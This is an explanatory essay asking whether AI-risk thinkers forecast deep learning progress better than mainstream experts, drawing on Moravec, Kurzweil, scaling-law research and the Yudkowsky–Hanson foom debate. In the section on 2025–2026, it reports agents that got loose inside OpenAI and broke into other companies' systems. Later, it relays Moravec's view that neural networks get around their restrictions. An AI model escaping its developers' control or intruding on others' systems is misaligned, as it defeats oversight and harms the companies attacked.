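# Did AI risk thinkers forecast deep learning progress better than mainstream experts?

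## The claim, who makes it and what would test it

Since the early 2000s a small network of philosophers, programmers and researchers has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. For most of that time the machines they feared did not exist, and most AI researchers paid little attention to the warnings. AI then improved much faster than most researchers had expected. Some people now also claim that those who worried early deserve more trust because they saw the technology coming and the mainstream missed it. Testing that claim means comparing what people predicted, and when, with what happened.

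### A former sceptic changes his mind

The journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) makes the claim in *The AI people have been right a lot*, where he criticizes his own earlier coverage. In the summer of 2015 he went to a conference at Google for effective altruists, people who use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good. He knew the movement for its work on malaria nets and cage-free eggs, but most of the attendees were talking about AI. In a scathing report for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he wrote that the computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

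Some advocates multiplied an astronomical number of future lives by a tiny chance that a donation would prevent extinction. Part of Matthews's case was that they had made this chance up, and that nobody could tell whether it was around 10⁻¹⁷ or around 10⁻⁶⁶. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the movement, replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that no real-world chance is as small as 10⁻⁶⁶, and that the case for working on AI risk did not depend on such calculations. He gave no date for the arrival of advanced AI. *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015), a reply by Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, dated powerful systems only to "at some point in the coming century". Both replies defended a use of charitable money and predicted very little about AI.

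Eleven years later, Matthews thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He doesn't blame himself for rejecting any one view of the dangers, because the people he met in 2015 disagreed about them and still do. His mistake was dismissing an idea they were all open to, that AI might improve quickly and upend social and economic life. He traces this to a habit of assuming that if the matter were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing, and to a distaste for anything that sounded like futurism.

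He cites three people he talked to at the conference who went on to shape the field: Chris Olah founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. He also cites the accurate forecasts for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's spending projections, which actual spending has surpassed. Because of this record, he now trusts "this specific community" much more, though he calls this a blunt rule. He still doubts predictions of 30% yearly economic growth but no longer dismisses them.

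The three careers are the weakest evidence here. A career choice can show that someone expects a field to matter, but not when, and these three people helped bring about what they expected. Matthews also says he doesn't remember everyone he met that weekend, and the ones he does remember became prominent. The forecasts for 2025 are better evidence of skill, but they cover only one year and start two years after ChatGPT's release.

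Matthews also discloses a connection to the people he praises. In December 2025 he joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until the previous month. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) took credit for having "jumpstarted" that field from 2015. According to its staff page, Matthews works on the Abundance and Growth Fund, which is not an AI safety programme. His employer's reputation gains if he is right, which is a reason to check the evidence but not to discard it.

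Matthews posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026, where the main replies were more about what the forecasters had achieved than about their forecasting. A long-standing sceptic doubted that AI safety organisations had produced any breakthrough, and thought companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway because customers dislike a black box. Another reader, who had once considered AI a "nothingburger", now thought the community had, if anything, expected progress to be too slow, but called whether it had done much about the risk "a different debate". A third suggested that early safety thinking might have started the AI race sooner and made it more intense. One enthusiast wanted to extend the same trust to researchers who think AI systems may have moral status, though forecasts about computer performance have no obvious bearing on that question.

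The blogger henryaj develops the complaint about the race in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent the training method that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Others in the movement found that language models improve predictably with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. henryaj admits that all this might have happened without them. But if the complaint is even partly true, it complicates the scoring, because some of the people who foresaw the technology also helped make their forecasts come true by building it.

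The historian Rutger Bregman makes a bolder version of the claim in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). He imagines one group of experts who sound reasonable but have been wrong for over a decade, and another who sound insane but have been right for as long. His main example of the first group is Ed Zitron, a technology commentator. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 of them wrong. But Zitron is not an AI researcher, and his record is easy to beat. The same piece mentions an earlier review of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, which found that both their predictions and their reasoning were generally wrong. Opinions also differ within effective altruism. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a Forum contributor describes going through old white papers and mailing lists and coming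 away with a lower opinion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the early worriers, and to some extent of the people around him.

A fair comparison needs groups that were not chosen for their forecasting results. The *AI risk community* here means people who took catastrophic AI risk seriously before about 2020 and belonged to the loose network around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, the discussion site LessWrong, effective altruism and allied research groups. *Mainstream experts* are AI researchers, and at times economists or professional forecasters, with no special attachment to that network. Both definitions are provisional, and several of the people who bet earliest on larger models fit neither cleanly. Concern about catastrophic AI risk alone no longer separates the groups. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026)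 cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad.

### Four claims that travel together

When people say that the AI risk community "was right", they may mean any of these:

1. AI would matter enormously.
2. It would come soon.
3. It would come by scaling deep learning, which means training the same general kind of program with more computing power and data.
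4. The people who said so are therefore reliable about the danger.

Matthews goes from the first to something near the fourth, with some one-year forecasts in between. Each step needs its own evidence.

Someone can hold the first claim without the second, as Hutchinson and her colleague did in 2015 with their "coming century". "Soon" also needs a definite meaning. A person who in 2000 expected superhuman machines by 2010 was right about the importance of AI but wrong about the date, and the events of 2026 don't change that. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes a similar distinction within the views now common in the community. Each of them, he observes, combines a belief about the direction of AI with one about its speed and scale, and the direction is easier to get right.

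The third claim is about method. Before deep learning took over, a forecaster could expect human-level AI within decades because computers were getting faster, because somebody would scan a brain and run it as software, or because a program would learn to rewrite itself. If AI then arrives on time by another route, the forecaster was right about the date for the wrong reasons, and a reader deciding whether to rely on the next forecast would want the reasoning to have been right too.

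The largest inferential step is from forecasting AI progress to forecasting danger. Expertise in deep learning does not settle whether AI is dangerous. The LessWrong essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* starts from the fact that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now share the community's alarm, while their fellow pioneer Yann LeCun does not. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) is sceptical of the forecast that AI will exterminate us, which is a separate matter from whether AI keeps improving.

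The chance of a catastrophe from powerful AI by some date is the chance that powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. The capability record is evidence about the first probability. Suppose a reader in 2015 put the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.05, for a total of 0.01. Ten years of fast progress might reasonably raise the first to 0.8 and the total to 0.04, without the reader deferring to anyone about danger. To change the second probability, the reader needs other evidence, such as predictions about how trained systems would behave, including whether they would deceive their developers or resist correction.

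Some trust may still carry over, because people who reasoned well about a strange subject while others laughed have shown a habit of mind that could help with the next one. But *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, another Forum post, draws on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to argue that accuracy drops quickly as the time horizon grows and that forecasts more than ten years out are almost useless for policy. If so, we can learn little from good one-year forecasts about a risk decades away. The same argument counts against anyone who is confident that the risk is small.

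### Deep learning and what it did, 2012 to 2026

A neural network is a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers called parameters. To classify a photograph, the network takes in the pixels as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a score for each possible label. The parameters start out random, so the scores are useless at first. During training, software compares the output with the right answer, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over a huge number of examples. The "deep" in deep learning refers to the many layers. A language model trains on text, and the right answer is the next word or word fragment in the passage, so nobody has to label anything. No programmer writes the rules that the network ends up following,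 so its developers can't simply look them up.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

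*Scaling* means increasing compute, data and parameters while changing the method little. In early 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these grow. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by only about a tenth, but this pattern held over many such increases, so forecasters could extrapolate it. *Effective compute* also counts improvements in algorithms. If hardware supplies ten times the compute and better algorithms make each operation worth three of the old ones, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

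The story usually starts with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two graphics cards and entered in a 2012 contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Even close observers were unsure what such results meant. *What on earth is going on with AI?*, an essay on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, describes how its writer saw neural networks begin to win competitions in 2011 and 2012, took a year off to study them, and concluded only that "there might be a change".

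In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A year later researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost every later language model. GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Opinion stayed divided. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he changed his mind at about this time and was then ridiculed by people who thought GPT-3 was no different in kind from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. The argument reached the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

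In late 2024, developers began training models by rewarding correct solutions to problems and letting them work at length before answering. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four sources of progress in this period: training on text, training by reward, longer computation when answering, and software that lets a model carry out tasks by itself as an agent. All four use more compute, so a believer in scaling can cite them as support. Someone who said in 2020 that bigger text predictors would not be enough can also fairly claim to have been right.

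By the end of 2025, AI agents were doing programming jobs that take a person hours. Looking back on the year since Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) report that Anthropic found in March 2026 that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in July agents that had got loose inside OpenAI broke into other companies' systems. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. That same month, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Bregman reports that AI led 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% in August.

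The economy has changed less. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, but Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. The first of the four claims is true in the sense that AI has become one of the most important technologies of its time. Some forecasters meant that AI would change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which has not happened yet and remains an open question.

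### What makes a forecast scorable

Anyone can find an old remark that fits these events. To be scored, a forecast needs a deadline, a definition precise enough for opponents to agree on whether the event happened, and a probability. "AI will transform society" has none of these. "AGI by 2030" has a deadline, but forecasters define AGI (artificial general intelligence) differently, so two of them could disagree about whether the same machine qualifies.

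Shlegeris, one of the three people Matthews remembers from 2015, recently made a forecast about danger that could be tested. Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him in November 2026 as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from going about life normally. The forecast has a number and a deadline, but its definition of harm is less precise. It includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so people could easily disagree about whether a bad year met it.

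For forecasts with all the parts, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event occurs after one forecaster gave it 25% and another gave it 10%, the first scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 and the second scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Neither expected the event, so in conversation both would count as wrong, but the first was less wrong. If the event had not occurred, the scores would have been 0.0625 and 0.01, and the second forecaster would have done better by a smaller margin.

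The error is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the event that Shlegeris gave a 20% chance doesn't happen in his year, he will score 0.04 and a sceptic who said 1% will score 0.0001. The sceptic will have the better score, although both thought this outcome more likely. Averaging over many questions helps if they are reasonably independent, but questions about AI in the same year mostly aren't. When progress speeds up, benchmark scores, revenues and the length of tasks that models can finish all tend to rise together, so a forecaster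 who expected fast progress tends to do better on all of them. Fifty such questions may therefore amount to only a handful of separate tests.

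## Moravec, Kurzweil and others who forecast from computing power

People were forecasting human-level AI from the price of computing long before MIRI existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, made his best-known estimate in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil followed with his own in 1999. Neither man came out of the AI risk community or wanted to stop the machines he expected. Other researchers, at Microsoft, Google and Baidu, measured how much programs improve with more data to learn from, but gave no date for human-level AI.

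### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's forecasts grew out of a disagreement with his supervisor, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only the right theory was missing. Moravec, who was trying to get a robot to see, thought they were far too slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he calculated that human vision does the work of 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image every second. The laboratory's standard computer took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He compared his colleagues to people designing aircraft without a decent engine, and wrote that even a shingle will fly if it has enough power.

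In the same essay, Moravec said that engineers could close the gap in ten years by wiring together a huge number of the new microprocessors. Nobody paid for such a machine, so the forecast was never properly tested, but it was almost certainly wrong. At the time, he estimated the brain's computing power at about a trillion operations per second, but twenty years later his estimate was a hundred times higher.

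For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he did the sum more carefully, and he revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The later version goes like this:

1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
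3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole.
4. The price of computing has fallen steadily for a century. Extend the trend until $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and read off the date.

Moravec forecast that inexpensive computers would match the human brain's speed in the 2020s. He estimated that speed by scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume. In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, which gave 10¹³ operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls expecting a $10,000 computer to reach that earlier figure by about 2020 or 2030.

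The date depends heavily on the doubling time. According to Moravec, an AI researcher's own computer ran about 500 million instructions per second in 1998. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes a 200,000-fold improvement, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If speed for a given price doubles every year, as he thought it was doing then, the machine arrives around 2016. Doubling every eighteen months gives 2024, and doubling every two years gives 2033.

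The brain estimate looks much shakier than the trend. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimized. Scaling up by Sandberg's neuron counts gives 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second. He wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but his own numbers make it too large. He also got 10¹⁶ by counting signals between groups of brain cells. The highest of these figures is ten thousand times the lowest. That is about thirteen doublings, or twenty years at eighteen months each, so a forecaster who uses an exponential trend can be very wrong about the brain and still get the date right to within a few decades.

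Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer with about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

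### What happened to the hardware, and what Moravec missed

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech built one that fast in 2004 from 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. Moravec also expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, comes close, with about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. It sold for $1,599, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Floating-point operations are not quite the instructions Moravec was counting, and the card's price excludes the rest of the computer, but adjusting for either would change the date by no more than a few years.

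Moravec forecast human-level AI separately and kept changing the date. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls putting it as little as ten years away in 1978, then twenty years away, then forty years away in 1988, and he says forty years again in 1998, which means 2038. He suspected he was too bold about the short run and too timid about the long run. People who praise the 1988 forecast are choosing the best of several he made.

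He also missed how the hardware would lead to intelligence. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when there were millions of real ones, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. But companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model. He estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, which is little guide to the computation needed to train one. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 would take about 95 years. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, asks about this gap in a list of interview questions, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), but calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate".

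Moravec did foresee part of how deep learning would develop. In the 1998 paper, he described large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside robots, learning from large sets of examples and passing the results on to every copy. Companies now make and distribute language models in roughly this way. But in his replies to the commentary, he said that more specialized designs seemed much better than neural networks for robots, and that the advantage of special-purpose chips such as graphics hardware might not last. AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Moravec gave that year, Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec did not take them seriously.

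Moravec also got the order of events wrong. He planned four generations of robots, one per decade, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Small robot vacuum cleaners did reach shops by 2005, as he forecast, but the multipurpose household robot he expected by 2010 did not. Programs learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggled with housework. This fits his observation that perception and movement need more computation than reasoning, but not his plan to build reasoning on top of them.

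The best objection at the time came from the economist Robin Hanson. Moravec's evidence that AI advances with computer speed came from chess, image analysis and speech recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, which faster computers don't supply. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second. Later events supported him on this point. GPT-3 acquired its knowledge by training on roughly a terabyte of text, without anyone writing it in. But that text came from the internet, and Moravec's curve doesn't account for the supply of data.

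### Kurzweil's dates and how they scored

Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected human-level AI by 2029, which he defined as passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he kept the date, halved the brain estimate, and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

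| Forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² | Very many linked microprocessors | Within ten years |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 computer | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 failed. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, compares it with a top-of-the-range iMac Pro, which cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations per second, about 1,800 times slower than Kurzweil had forecast. The best graphics cards of 2019 were still roughly a hundred times too slow, even if low-precision arithmetic counts. The same iMac met Moravec's 1988 target, at about the price he remembered giving.

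Even so, Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks like one of the better forecasts anyone made in the 1990s. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argues that human-level AI has already arrived. If that is right, Kurzweil was slightly too cautious. A stricter test is his unsettled 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029. Whoever wins, his arithmetic deserves less credit for the date than it seems to. A shortfall of 1,800 times is about eleven doublings, so by his own method human-level AI should have been delayed by sixteen years or more. It wasn't, because companies trained networks in data centres and needed neither a brain's worth of computing on a desk nor a reverse-engineered brain.

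Kurzweil's 1999 book also describes daily life in 2009 and 2019 in some detail, which allows a broader test of his forecasting. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to mark the predictions. Those for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for ten years ahead. Those for 2019 did much worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 people made 3,078 judgements on 105 predictions, and more than half came out strongly wrong. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 computers would have largely disappeared into walls, furniture, clothing and jewellery, and that people would see virtual reality through their glasses and contact lenses. His prediction that people would be starting relationships with artificial companions, teachers and lovers was wrong in 2019 but came true a few years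 later.

In a 2010 review, Kurzweil rated himself far more generously, counting 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Some of the difference comes from how the predictions were counted and interpreted. According to the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, he and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently, and "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y or that it is Y at least once. One of the volunteers required every part of a prediction to hold and accepted only 10% to 20% of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* ran into similar trouble when it tried to score his predictions. Armstrong's volunteers were independent of Kurzweil, but they came largely from LessWrong, so the AI risk community was judging an outsider's forecasts. Even so, it is hard to see how a friendlier panel could have accepted his prediction of computers in jewellery.

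### Researchers who measured the returns to scale

Meanwhile, researchers who weren't trying to forecast dates were finding that simple programs improved a great deal with more data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research studied the small problem of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Ordinary edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on as much of it as they could collect. Earlier work had typically used a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and all the methods they tried were still improving at that size. The choice of method mattered less than the amount of text, and they suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between better algorithms and more data.

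Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made the point more generally in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that in speech recognition and translation, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They advised researchers to learn from unlabelled text because there is so much more of it, and language models were later trained this way. But the systems they had in mind mostly counted words and phrases, and the essay does not single out deep neural networks as the method to scale.

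The Baidu work put numbers on the trend. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took good neural networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained each kind on a small slice of its data, often a thousandth, then on a slice twice as large, and so on. At each step they searched for the model size that suited that much data. The whole exercise used about fifty years of computing time on graphics processors. In every field the error followed a power law,

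ε(m) = α · m^β

where ε is the error on new examples, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls.

For translation, β was about −0.128, so ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.128), or about 0.74. A system that gets 40% of its words or word fragments wrong would get about 30% wrong with ten times the text and 22% with a hundred times. Halving the error takes about 225 times the data. Most theoretical work had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 four times the data would have halved the error. Measured values across the four fields ran from −0.07 to −0.35, so progress was predictable but required large increases in data. Better network designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data grew, which suggested that a laboratory could make steady progress by adding data and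 computers while it waited for new ideas.

Hestness and colleagues describe limits to the curve. With very little data a model does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at a floor set by the problem. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) adds that the Baidu results can't be used to predict the error of a particular model of a given size, and tries to predict it from model size and the amount of data together. OpenAI's 2020 curves also included compute. None of these formulas includes a measure of human-level intelligence. A lower error means better translations, for example, but it takes a further argument to conclude that a machine could do a scientist's job.

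Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, gave the view its best-known statement in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power later did better. The essay came out a year before GPT-3 and seems prescient now, but it is mostly about the past and gives no date, probability or threshold, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Sutton doubts that language models are the best example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn by imitating people and not from their own experience.

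### Foresight without alarm

Moravec expected machines to replace humanity and was content with that. In a passage of *Mind Children* reproduced by organism.earth, humanity is "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which he describes as a future rather than oblivion. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he imagined a bankrupt company abandoning its robots in space, where they become superintelligent wildlife and eventually plunder the Earth for materials. According to the headline, he wasn't worried. So he shared one of the AI risk community's central predictions, that machines could push people aside, but disagreed that this would be bad.

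Kurzweil took the dangers more seriously than his reputation suggests. He gave them a chapter in *The Singularity Is Near*, and conceded in the book that no purely technical safeguard would reliably contain a hostile superintelligence. But he expected people to merge with their machines and share the benefits, and City Journal's *Something Like Fire* still places him among the optimists.

Moravec and Kurzweil show that a person could foresee the importance of computing power without being alarmed by it. They also had the idea before the AI risk community did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later the community's most prominent academic, announced Moravec's paper on a mailing list in March 1998. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he followed Moravec in using estimates of the brain's computing power and hardware trends to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third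 of the new century. Others in the community were less convinced. Hanson had objections, and Yudkowsky rejected Moravec's reasoning outright.

But Moravec's success doesn't count as a success for the mainstream. He had a post at a leading robotics institute, but by his own account many long-established AI researchers scoffed at his dates and thought a few centuries more believable. Gwern says that hardly anyone believed him until the past few years. If "mainstream experts" means most AI researchers in 1998, they missed this. The Microsoft, Google and Baidu teams were closer to the centre of the field, but they claimed much less. Even these teams weren't clearly separate from AI risk thinkers. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier Baidu paper, on speech recognition, that showed the same kind of curve in 2016, and its lead author was Dario Amodei, an early effective altruist.

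Moravec's mistake about neural networks also affected his views on control. He had assumed that engineers would write a robot's motives into it in detail, but developers train neural networks and cannot set their motives that way. Huxiu reports that he now sees the ways these networks get around their restrictions as a sign that control won't work very well, and that he thinks people will have to make way for them regardless. His 1998 forecast of computing power held up well, but his picture of obedient robots depended on a kind of machine that nobody went on to build.

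## Yudkowsky's early forecasts and his debate with Robin Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought little of Moravec's method of using hardware to forecast when AI would arrive. As a young man he predicted dates himself, and those forecasts failed. By 2008 he had stopped giving dates and was arguing, mostly with the economist Robin Hanson, about how advanced AI would come about. That debate is harder to judge, and readers who have tried still disagree about who did better.

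### Dates that passed

Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI collected Yudkowsky's early forecasts in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). One was about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In 1999, Yudkowsky believed that Eric Drexler, who had popularized the idea, expected it around 2013. Yudkowsky himself guessed "no later than 2010". He thought nanotechnology was powerful enough to destroy the planet and that somebody would almost certainly misuse it, so he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build AGI itself. Nothing like the nanotechnology Yudkowsky had described existed by the end of 2010.

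In his other forecast, from 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, which according to its documentation would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky also wrote long designs for a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. As late as 2005 he thought a very small group could build such an AI if its members were brilliant enough. Garfinkel had only skimmed the technical documents, but he knew of no promising later work that built on them.

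Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel thinks the forecast still deserves some weight because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current belief that a new technology will probably kill everyone soon. He also complains that Yudkowsky's published account of his early mistakes explains why he took so long to see that a powerful AI would be hard to make safe, but doesn't discuss why his dates were wrong. It seems reasonable to discount the 1999 forecast heavily for his age, and to discount the 2005 plan less because it came after the period he disavowed.

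One commenter on the post defended the early dates by noting that in 1999 Yudkowsky had also called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would far surpass humans. If that was his median, the commenter argued, he might have put another 30% on the 2020s, when the commenter expects it to happen. Most people in 1999, by the commenter's reckoning, would have given that decade a probability of zero, or perhaps 1%.

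This defence depends on which question is scored. On "superhuman AI by the end of 2020", which didn't happen, Yudkowsky's 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a sceptic's 1% gets 0.0001, where lower is better. On "by the end of 2030", which is still open, Yudkowsky's 80% would score 0.04 and the sceptic's 3% would score 0.94 if it happens. The defence also relies on the better of Yudkowsky's two dates, since by 2001 he had moved his best guess about ten years earlier. He also wasn't alone in taking the idea seriously. Kurzweil published his date of 2029 in the same year, and it looks better than either of Yudkowsky's.

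### "A brain in a box in a basement"

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson spent several weeks arguing on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about what would happen once machines could think. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints those posts, along with a transcript of their 2011 live debate at the trading firm Jane Street and some later essays.

Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, probably within the century. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI would improve so much within weeks or hours that it could produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. He pictured a small team, much like the hopeful AGI projects of the time, combining some deep new insights with other scientists' published work to write a program smart enough to reprogram itself. The program would then keep improving without the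 team's help. He used a borrowed phrase for this scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement".

Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI that improves its own design also becomes better at designing, whereas people's brains stay the same when they improve their tools. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron releases. Suppose each improvement to an AI makes possible *k* further improvements of the same size, on average. If *k* is below 1, the total, including the first improvement, is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in *k* can therefore determine whether progress dies out or explodes, and Yudkowsky thought a steady pace in between was very unlikely. He used the comparison loosely, and warned that equations of this sort can't really describe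 a self-improving AI.

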